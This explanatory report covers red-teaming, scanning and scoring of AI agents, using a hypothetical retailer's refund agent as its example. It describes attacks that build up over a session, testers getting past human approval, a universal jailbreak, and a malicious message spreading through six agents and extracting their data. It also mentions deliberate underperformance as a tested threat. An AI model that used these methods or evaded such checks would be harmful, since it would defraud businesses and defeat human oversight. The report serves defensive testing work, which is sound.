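The retailer decides to fix the first two. It changes the payment tool so that refunds go only to the original payment card and only after the warehouse scans the returned goods. The testers then repeat the successful attacks, try new ones against the changed parts, and rerun the honest requests. OWASP recommends testing at least before each deployment and updating the attacks as methods improve.

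Developers of large models work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Rerunning old attacks shows whether past fixes still hold, and new attacks can reveal unknown weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeated cycles of breaking and fixing. It cautions that a fix can introduce new risks, so a single retest may come too early to catch them.

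### What changes when the system is an agent

OWASP divides penetration testing of AI agents into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools it can call, the surrounding infrastructure, and messages between agents. Suppose the refund agent also exchanges messages with a courier company's agent to confirm deliveries. The retailer and its testers might write the following plan before they start and fill in the last column afterwards. The numbers are illustrative.

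| Layer | What the testers want to know | Minimum coverage, set in advance | What they completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Can a message or document turn the model against the retailer? | 200 single messages and 40 long conversations, 20 runs each | All the messages, but only 25 conversations |
| Tools | Does the payment tool accept a refund that breaks the policy? | Every limit, with requests sent straight to the tool | Everything |
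| Infrastructure | Can testers find passwords, or get the agent to suppress its own logs? | Every interface a customer can reach, plus the logs | Everything except the logs |
| Messages between agents | Does the refund agent believe false messages from the courier's agent? | Every type of message | Nothing, because the courier refused permission |

The last column lists the gaps as findings, so the retailer's managers won't mistake the untested link to the courier's agent for a safe one. Setting the minimum beforehand also makes it harder for testers who run out of time to dismiss the remaining conversations as unimportant.

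The plan counts single messages and long conversations separately because safeguards that stop the first may fail against the second. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of red teaming against deployed agents. It reports that attacks that built up gradually over a session were highly effective and hard to detect, because no single step looked clearly abnormal. Most of the systems could not analyse behaviour across a whole session.

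Microsoft's testers got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. In several exercises, they went from an outside input to serious harm, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. Many of the most damaging attacks also began with the system disclosing details of its design. Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "very high" instead of giving counts, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often an attack would work on another company's agent.

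Some failures appear only when agents interact. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a particular person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in the test group and extracted private data from each. It kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added invented evidence.

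These case studies cover one platform, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, so newer agents may do better. A few agents also acted protectively, which limited the spread of attacks. Better models would still need this kind of test. A message can't spread through a network if the test contains only one agent, so the retailer needs the courier's permission to include its agent, or a realistic substitute for that agent.

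Coverage plans also go out of date. Microsoft published its first list of failure modes for agents in April 2025 and added seven categories in June 2026. One covers agents that operate software by looking at the screen, where images can carry hidden instructions. A retailer that copied the 2025 list into its plan could meet all its targets without testing for this.

### People, software and mixed teams

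Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which tested targets ranging from bare models to finished products. They found that automation helps testers cover more risks, but that people remain essential for judging harm, especially where it depends on specialist knowledge, language or culture. Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one case, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing product. A team that only wrote prompts could easily have missed it. OWASP similarly asks for teams with expertise in both AI and conventional software attacks.

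Software did far better in one direct comparison. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that generates attacks, keeps the promising ones and varies them further, with rules that spread the attacks across six categories of threat. They tested it against GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, and gave every method the same number of queries.

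| Method | Validated vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' automated system | 47 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 |
| Attack templates | 18 |
| Manual testing by experts | 12 |

This result is more impressive because the query budgets were equal, and software normally benefits from making far more attempts than a person can. The automated system also kept finding new weaknesses after the other methods had levelled off. But the comparison covers one fairly small model, and the six categories include problems such as deliberate underperformance, which wouldn't interest a refund fraudster. A person who spends a week learning how a payment system works may also use very few queries, so a query budget leaves out much of the expert's work.

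*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, explains why human and automated attackers are generally difficult to compare. Open competitions attract both highly skilled attackers and beginners, so the average entrant's success rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. Counting attempts until the first success is also misleading, because an automated attack may need many more attempts and still finish sooner. The study uses both kinds of attacker and treats both as important.

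For the retailer, a mixed team of people and software seems sensible. People can work out which frauds would pay and how the payment tool might fail. Software can then try each idea in hundreds of forms and repeat all of them whenever the model changes. At least one person should read a sample of the results, since an automated judge may count a harmless reply as a success or miss a costly one.

### Who the testers work for

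Internal testers know the system and can usually see its prompts, tools and logs. They can start before launch and keep testing until the fixes work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reviews the main criticisms of relying on them. In-house teams may know too much about the system to test it blind, may lack diversity, and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm, which may differ from the ones users would choose. An internal team at the retailer might concentrate on lost money and give little thought to an agent that wrongly accuses customers of fraud.

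External specialists are less attached to the product and may bring attacks that the company has never seen. But their independence is limited, because the client normally sets the scope and decides what they may publish. They also need time to understand an unfamiliar system, so a short engagement can end just as they become effective.

Government testers can examine products from several competing developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, although safeguards were improving. The institute also tested the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including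 in long agent sessions. OpenAI's choice of queries doesn't weaken the finding that the safeguards failed on all of them, but it would have been a significant limitation if the safeguards had held.

Public exercises recruit people whom laboratories would not normally hire. Kennedy and colleagues describe three from 2024, organised by the non-profit Humane Intelligence with public bodies. In a NIST pilot, 457 adults living in the United States enrolled to attack three language models online. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser, and plot spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference, where two teams tested office software from four companies. A third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias in nine countries and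 languages.

Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that public red-team exercises deliver meaningful results and could help smaller firms that can't afford a red team. Their paper gives no success rates and doesn't compare public testers with a professional team on the same system, so it is better evidence that public exercises are practical than that they find more flaws than professionals do. A retailer with customers in several countries might still learn a lot from testers who write to the agent in their own languages.

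### Instructions, access and time

The wording of instructions also affects what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

They then simulated exercises in which one AI model attacked five target models, including a copy of itself, and only the instructions changed. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The attacking model generated 100 attacks per target from each version. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

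| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Some differences are larger than the averages for detail suggest. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, and 5.3% when they named one grave harm. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model was much safer. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because a broad instruction also lets the attacker pursue easier goals.

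Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. All five targets came from two developers, Mistral and the maker of the GLM models, so the choice of target would probably matter more in a more varied set. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than they look, because the five original texts that had or lacked these features may have differed in other ways that could explain the results. The study used no human testers. A replication with a stronger, proprietary model as attacker and as target showed the same main patterns.

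They conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the testers' instructions. This goes a little too far, since a single confirmed attack proves that a weakness exists whatever the testers had read. But their advice to publish or at least describe the instructions is sound. If the retailer's brief mentions only refunds, a report with no leaked addresses may just mean that nobody looked for any.

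The result of a red-team exercise can depend on how much access and time the attacker is assumed to have. In an example from OWASP's guidance, testers check whether small changes to a photograph can mislead a model that estimates a horse's age. They skip attacks that need the model's internal parameters, because an outsider is very unlikely to steal them. They then try attacks that use only the model's answers and find nothing harmful. But the threat model includes a machine-learning expert with several days available, so the testers train their own copy of the model on a database of horse photographs and prepare attacks against the copy. One of these attacks also causes unacceptable harm on the original model, so the system fails. It would probably have passed if the testers had assumed the attacker had only an afternoon.

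The retailer faces a similar choice over whether to show the testers its system prompt and list of tools. Withholding them makes the test resemble an outsider's first few hours with the agent. But Microsoft's testers often extracted these details from the system itself, so a determined attacker may soon have them too. Sharing them at the start lets the testers spend their two weeks on the attacks someone would try after learning them.

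### The tests behind GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) on the model without the safeguards it uses in production, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful requests. The results therefore describe one layer of the defences, and a user trying to jailbreak the finished product would also have to get past those safeguards.

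In one test, OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused at a high rate and its predecessors did worse. OpenAI says this was expected, because the attacks were designed to beat the older models. OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attackers.

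A second, more informative test used automated attackers that could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI had also kept these attackers out of training. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This rule is close to the worst-case standard that robustness requires, and Astra did better under it than earlier models.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with its own attacks and an outside company's. Astra resisted 99.79% of the instructions planted by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent, compared with 96.23% for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attack, so Astra had already been trained against the same kind of attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, using 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions.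 Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 0.21% and 8.5% figures differ partly because the first is an average per query and the second allows 15 attempts. The attacks and safeguards also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of hiring outsiders. It does show why a buyer should ask for more than the best number. OpenAI reports the effort behind these tests in attempts, without giving working hours or the number of people, so it is hard to compare them with two specialists working for a fortnight.

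### What the law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 sets no minimum number of testing hours and no pass mark, and it does not require the testers to be independent.

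The EU AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act mostly uses "robustness" to mean resistance to errors and faults, and treats resistance to deliberate attack as part of cybersecurity. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but neither article requires a red-team exercise.

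These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The retailer probably has neither duty, because it buys its model from someone else and customer refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The law may well require its supplier to red-team the model, but that test would not cover the retailer's payment tool or document uploads.

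## How vulnerability assessments find and grade weaknesses

A red-team exercise takes skilled people a lot of time, so organisations also use scanners, which send an AI system a standard set of attacks and report how many worked. The retailer could scan its refund agent after every change and save the red team for major releases. But a scan covers mostly known kinds of weakness, and its results depend heavily on the software that classifies each attack as a success or failure.

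### Inside a scanner

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe an open-source scanner of that name, developed largely at NVIDIA. They modelled it on network scanners, which send packets to machines and analyse the replies. It has four main parts:

- A generator connects the scanner to its target. It can be anything that returns text when given text, so the retailer could connect garak to the refund agent's own web interface and include the production filters in the test.
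- Probes contain the attacks. Each probe aims at one kind of weakness, such as obeying planted instructions or writing malware, and may send thousands of prompts.
- Detectors read the target's responses and mark each one as a hit (the attack worked) or a pass.
- Buffs alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, to see whether a variation gets a different result.

By December 2025, garak had 33 categories of probe, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Most probes use a fixed set of prompts. A few adapt, using a model trained on past successful attacks to converse with the target.

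At the end of a run, garak gives the user a failure rate for each probe and a log of every hit. Its *Reporting* page explains two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one absolute and one relative to other recently tested models. When garak combines grades, it takes the lowest so that good results elsewhere can't hide a serious failure, as they can in the SANS questionnaire, which takes an average.

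The refund agent's relative grade could fall without any change to the agent if the models in the comparison set get better. garak's maintainers prefer recent open-weight models for the set, and acknowledge that frequent updates to it make runs hard to compare.

The retailer would also have to add its own probes for refund fraud, and a way to check the payment log, because garak's standard detectors read only the agent's replies.

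### How often detectors are wrong

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four scanners against four language models. The scanners were garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval (which concentrates on insecure code) and one from the company Giskard. The researchers then labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to check the scanners' detectors.

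| Scanner | Attack prompts | Main type of detector | Reported jailbreak success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | Text matching | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | Pattern matching | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 330 | Language model | 9% |
| Giskard | 190 | Language model | 7.8% |

All four rates in the last column describe the same model. They differ partly because the scanners use different attacks, but also because the detectors were often wrong. In the worst case, garak's misclassified 37% of successful attacks. PyRIT's detectors were the most reliable on average, although they had fewer results to classify because its prompt set was much smaller.

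One detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, and so passed a response in which the model offered to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the response lacked a colon. Detectors that use a language model made different mistakes. In one case, Giskard's software invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, then marked a good refusal as a failure for not meeting it.

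Those were versions from late 2024. Some of the same Fujitsu researchers later tested a newer version of garak in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories, then had both garak's default detectors and a general-purpose model, Grok-4.1, judge every response. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

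To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee for those 22 categories. The figures below show the share of verdicts that matched the referee's.

| Attack category | garak's default detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Prompt injection | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
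| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The referee is also a model. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, which is decent support, but the annotator was the paper's first author and already knew the project. The 2% score on misleading claims is so low that the default detector and the referee probably defined success differently. The overall figures leave out the three categories where the two judges mostly agreed, so the default detectors would probably be more than 72% accurate on a full scan.

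Using Grok-4.1 for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, far less than a day of a specialist's time would cost. The default detectors still did better in four categories, and the most accurate combination replaced only 17 of the 22. The retailer's cheapest improvement might be to have someone read a sample of hits and passes from each category before acting on the rates.

garak's developers now measure their detectors against labelled examples. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of reported hits that are real, and recall as the share of real hits that the detector finds. The F1 score combines them:

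F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score above 0.8 counts as "excellent". A detector that never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of successful attacks would earn that rating, with an F1 of about 0.82. That may be good enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but not for deciding that a serious weakness is absent. Some detectors' accuracy has not been measured, and garak calculates confidence intervals for these as though the detector were perfect. A narrow interval may then mean only that the scanner made the same mistake many times.

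### Flaws in code and weaknesses in behaviour

A vulnerability assessment of the refund agent covers ordinary software as well as the model. Harguess and Ward would have assessors check, for example, whether anyone outside the company can reach a debugging page, whether the retailer signs its model files so that it can detect tampering, and who has permission to retrain the model. If the debugging page is open, an engineer can close it and confirm that it stays closed.

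Weaknesses in the model's behaviour are harder to locate. No particular line of code let the red team's argument win a wrongful refund in 3 of 20 runs, so there is no faulty line to replace. The retailer can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or ask its supplier for further training. Any of these may reduce the argument's success rate to 1 in 200 without removing the weakness, and a slightly different argument may still work as well as the original did.

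Whether a behaviour is a weakness depends on the context. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the same output may be a failure in one application and harmless in another, and they call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". A model that discusses competitors' prices is useful on a shopping site, but might embarrass the retailer. By contrast, a memory error in the software that opens uploaded files is a fault regardless of who runs it.

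Repairs to a model's behaviour may also be temporary. Derczynski and colleagues describe models that change while in use, so an attack that fails one day may work the next, or the reverse. An update to a hosted model can bring back an old weakness even if the retailer has changed nothing. Conventional bugs sometimes return too, but a company that controls its own code can see what changed and write an exact test for the old fault. With a hosted model, the retailer has to repeat its attacks many times and compare how often they succeed.

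The most lasting fix for a behavioural weakness is often a conventional software control, such as the payment tool's rule that refunds go only to the original card.

### The CVE catalogue and CVSS scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed product flaw its own identifier. For example, CVE-2026-56132 is a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that lets certain inputs overflow a block of memory, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). If the refund agent's upload software contains an affected version, a conventional scanner can match it to the catalogue, and the retailer can install the corrected one. The catalogue is much less help with a weakness in the retailer's own system prompt, because no other company uses that prompt.

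The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. The current version, CVSS 4.0, bases the score on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Assessors rate that damage separately for the vulnerable system and for any other systems the flaw affects.

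Version 0.8 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) includes ten worked scoring examples for AI agents. The scenarios are invented, but the CVSS method is the same as for entries in the CVE catalogue. In one, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, without setting off any monitoring, until the assistant gives inaccurate answers.

| CVSS metric | OWASP's setting | Reason |
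|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The assistant is online |
| Attack complexity | High | Gradual manipulation takes skill and repeated trials |
| Special conditions | None | The attack needs no unusual configuration |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no special account |
| User interaction | Active | The attacker has to hold a conversation |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Low | The answers are inaccurate, but no large leak follows |
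| Availability | None | The assistant keeps running |
| Effects on other systems | None | The damage stays in the assistant |

The CVSS calculator places this combination in one of 270 groups that experts have ranked by severity, then adjusts the score within the group. The result is 2.1, or Low.

OWASP's setting for user interaction looks like a mistake. In CVSS 4.0, that metric covers only people other than the attacker, such as a victim who has to open a file. If the attacker talks to the assistant without anyone else's help, the setting should be None, which raises the score to 6.3 (Medium). A published severity score can therefore depend a lot on one judgement by the assessor, which is a good reason to ask for the settings as well as the score.

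Even a correct CVSS score misses much of what matters about an agent:

- Autonomy: the base score has no separate input for whether the refund agent pays immediately or waits for an employee.
- Persistence: a false instruction might affect one conversation, or stay in the agent's memory and affect every customer for a month.
- Spread: assessors can record damage to other systems, but the score doesn't show whether an attack stops at the next agent or keeps going, as the message in Microsoft's six-agent test did.
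- Irreversibility: CVSS 4.0 has an optional label for how well a system recovers, but the label doesn't affect the score. Restoring a deleted order from a backup is very different from trying to recover money that has left the country.

CVSS also has no metric for an attack's success rate or the amount of money lost. It treats a wrongful refund as a loss of integrity, whether the refund costs the retailer $40 or $5,000.

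### OWASP's added factors

AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's capabilities. Assessors rate ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. If B is the CVSS score and F the sum of the ten factors, then:

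AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

T is 1 if attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

OWASP gives the manipulated assistant a factor total of 6.5. With no mitigation and a working demonstration:

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

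The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High, but part of this increase is doubtful even under OWASP's own rules. OWASP gives the assistant full marks for self-modification because its goal shifts during the attack, but the scoring guide reserves full marks for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5. A 0.5 would lower the flaw's score to 6.7, which is Medium.

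Some of the ten factors are well justified. Autonomy removes a chance to stop an attack, memory makes it last, and connections to other agents let it spread. Others are less well justified. Nearly every agent built on a language model takes instructions in natural language, so that factor does little to distinguish agents. Unpredictability makes an attack harder to test for, but an attack that works once in 50 attempts is usually less dangerous than one that works every time. No factor covers irreversibility, although one of OWASP's examples of tool misuse is an agent that permanently destroys data.

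All ten factors have equal weight, and OWASP supports them in its scoring chapters with arguments and examples rather than data on actual harm. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation value a "provisional anchor" that it expects to adjust as organisations report results.

The formula has a bigger problem than the choice of factors. Write k for (F ÷ 10) × T. Before mitigation, the score is then:

(1 − k) × B + k × 10

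This is a weighted average of the flaw's own severity and the maximum score. In the assistant's case k is 0.63, so the flaw's severity gets only 37% of the weight. If the refund agent has a factor total of 6, CVSS scores of 3.0 and 8.0 for two flaws rise to 7.1 and 9.2. The order stays the same as long as the retailer applies the same factors, threat value and mitigation to both, but the minor flaw now looks urgent. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

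The factors barely change scores near the top of the scale. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the score for an agent with broad access to internal systems rises from 9.4 to 9.9. Requiring a human to approve every action could well prevent the attack, but the score would still round to 9.9 after the autonomy rating fell from 1 to 0. Assessors could also record the approval requirement as a mitigation, but even a mitigation that makes the harm impossible removes at most a third of the score.

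OWASP advises teams to limit an agent's powers when most of a score comes from the uplift, and says patching the flaw alone will not materially reduce the risk. The advice is sensible, but OWASP confuses the score with the risk in its claim about patching, since a patch that fully removes a flaw leaves nothing to exploit.

OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, which are only good for ranking, although the formula adds up ten rankings. For now, the ten factors are more useful as a list of questions about an agent than as terms in an equation. The retailer would learn more from being told that the flaw persists between customers and that nobody can reverse the payments than from a rating of 8.4.

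### Checking requirements on one system

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* takes a different approach. It lists 191 testable requirements in twelve chapters, from training data to monitoring, and assigns each one to a verification level:

1. Level 1 covers essential controls for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools.
2. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, which includes most systems in production.
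3. Level 3 is for systems that need protection against sophisticated attacks, such as those in critical infrastructure.

Unlike maturity levels, these levels apply to a system rather than an organisation. The retailer chooses a target level before the assessment, based on what could go wrong with this agent, and the assessor then checks each requirement. The refund agent deals with customers and their money, so Level 2 would be the natural choice. The retailer's internal tool for summarising meetings might need only Level 1, and that would not make the company less mature.

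OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance framework. One AISVS requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". An assessor would look up when the refund agent's credentials last changed, whereas for the SANS questionnaire the retailer would describe how it manages agents' credentials across the company. A company with an excellent credentials policy could fail the AISVS requirement because one team forgot to apply the policy, and a maturity assessment based on a sample of projects may miss that gap.

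Meeting a requirement does not guarantee much resistance to attack. The credentials rule, as worded, sets no maximum interval, so a schedule of once every ten years would satisfy it. Requirements about behaviour are harder to assess, because inspection alone won't show how often a filter fails. AISVS has a chapter on adversarial robustness, and OWASP's accompanying wiki covers open research questions and the maturity of the available tools. With this information, a careful assessor can report which verdicts are based on inspection and which on a limited number of attacks.

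### Proofs that cover every input

Scanners and red teams try a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within set limits. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

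The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed software generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote proofs that the programs met them. The proofs were about 180 million lines long and written for Rocq, a program that checks each step. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including the libexpat flaw described above.

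Each proof shows that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the probability of failure p(x) is zero for every input x, including inputs no tester would think of, a guarantee that no number of clean scans could provide.

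The proofs guarantee nothing outside their limits. A library can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in the point, but it is clearly right, because a flawless proof of the wrong property gives no protection.

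This is the main obstacle to proving that the refund agent's model behaves well. "Never believe a dishonest customer" is harder to state exactly than "never exceed 64 megabytes", and even an honest employee couldn't promise it. The payment tool is a better candidate for proof. The retailer could try to prove that the tool never pays more than $200 without valid staff approval, whatever message the model sends. If the proof's assumptions held, even a completely successful jailbreak would not get past that limit, though an employee could still approve the wrong refund for more than $200.

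## What an attack success rate measures and when two can be compared

Scanners and red teams usually report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. Companies compare ASRs to show that one model is safer than another, or that a fix worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and Microsoft colleagues, 2025) uses tools from medical statistics and the social sciences to argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

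### The probability behind the rate

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment in a clinical trial survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who recommends the new treatment also assumes that future patients would survive more often on it, and so treats the 65% as an estimate of the probability of three-year survival in a wider population.

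An ASR is an estimate in the same way. If testers achieve 12 of 40 goals against the refund agent, the 30% describes those 40 goals in that test. The retailer wants to know the underlying probability, which depends on four choices:

- The goals: obtaining $20 refunds may be much easier than obtaining other customers' addresses.
- The attack conditions: these include the attacker's access, time and methods, and the version of the agent under attack.
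- The success criterion: an attack might count as soon as the agent promises a refund, or only once the money has gone.
- The way of counting: the testers might allow one try per goal or a hundred.

Changing any of these can change the probability, even if the agent stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first three a "probabilistic threat model". This is an ordinary threat model plus a statement of how common each goal is, such as how often fraudsters try each kind of refund fraud.

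They then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the underlying probabilities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability, which requires that the test goals represent the goals of interest and that the judge apply the intended criterion accurately. Running more tests fixes neither problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

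### Four rates from one test

Suppose the testers try each of the retailer's four goals 100 times. They get money back for unreturned goods 9 times and a refund above $200 without approval 3 times, but never divert a refund or obtain an address. No single wording achieves more than one goal.

| What the testers count | ASR |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 12 of 400, or 3% |
| Goals achieved at least once in 100 tries | 2 of 4, or 50% |
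| Goals achieved with the single best wording | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Goals achieved on the first try | Most likely 0 of 4 |

All four figures are correct. The 50% matters most to a fraudster who can keep trying. The 3% works out to about one success in 33 attempts, which is useful to staff who watch for repeated failures.

Published rates use several of these methods. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports on a prompt-injection competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and calculates rates over all attempts. A model could have a very low rate by this method even if attackers eventually achieved most of their goals against it. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for different calculations, and often leave the calculation out of the code they publish.

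### What repeated tries do

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1%, this is about 10% over 10 tries, 60% over 90 and 98% over 392.

The 392 comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and had a judge rate that one. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), refines a piece of text over 500 steps, and they gave it one response per goal. They reported ASRs of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their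 method was more effective.

Their method may be more effective than GCG, but these numbers can't show that, because one is close to a best-of-392 rate and the other is a single-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, by testing 392 of the versions it produces along the way.

They also reran the Generation Exploitation test, this time with 49 responses per goal under every setting. For the 13B model, the single-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings. As the settings became more random, the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 tries rose much earlier.

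The ASR over many tries can rise while the average success probability per try stays the same, because the ASR also depends on how p varies across goals. Suppose two goals have success probabilities of 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.2, and 49 tries will almost certainly achieve the first goal but never the second, so the ASR is 50%. If a more random setting makes both probabilities 0.2, the average is unchanged, but 49 tries will almost certainly achieve both goals, for an ASR of about 100%.

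Repeated tries can even make a jailbreak look unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should at least show that it succeeds more often than the unmodified prompt does in the same number of tries.

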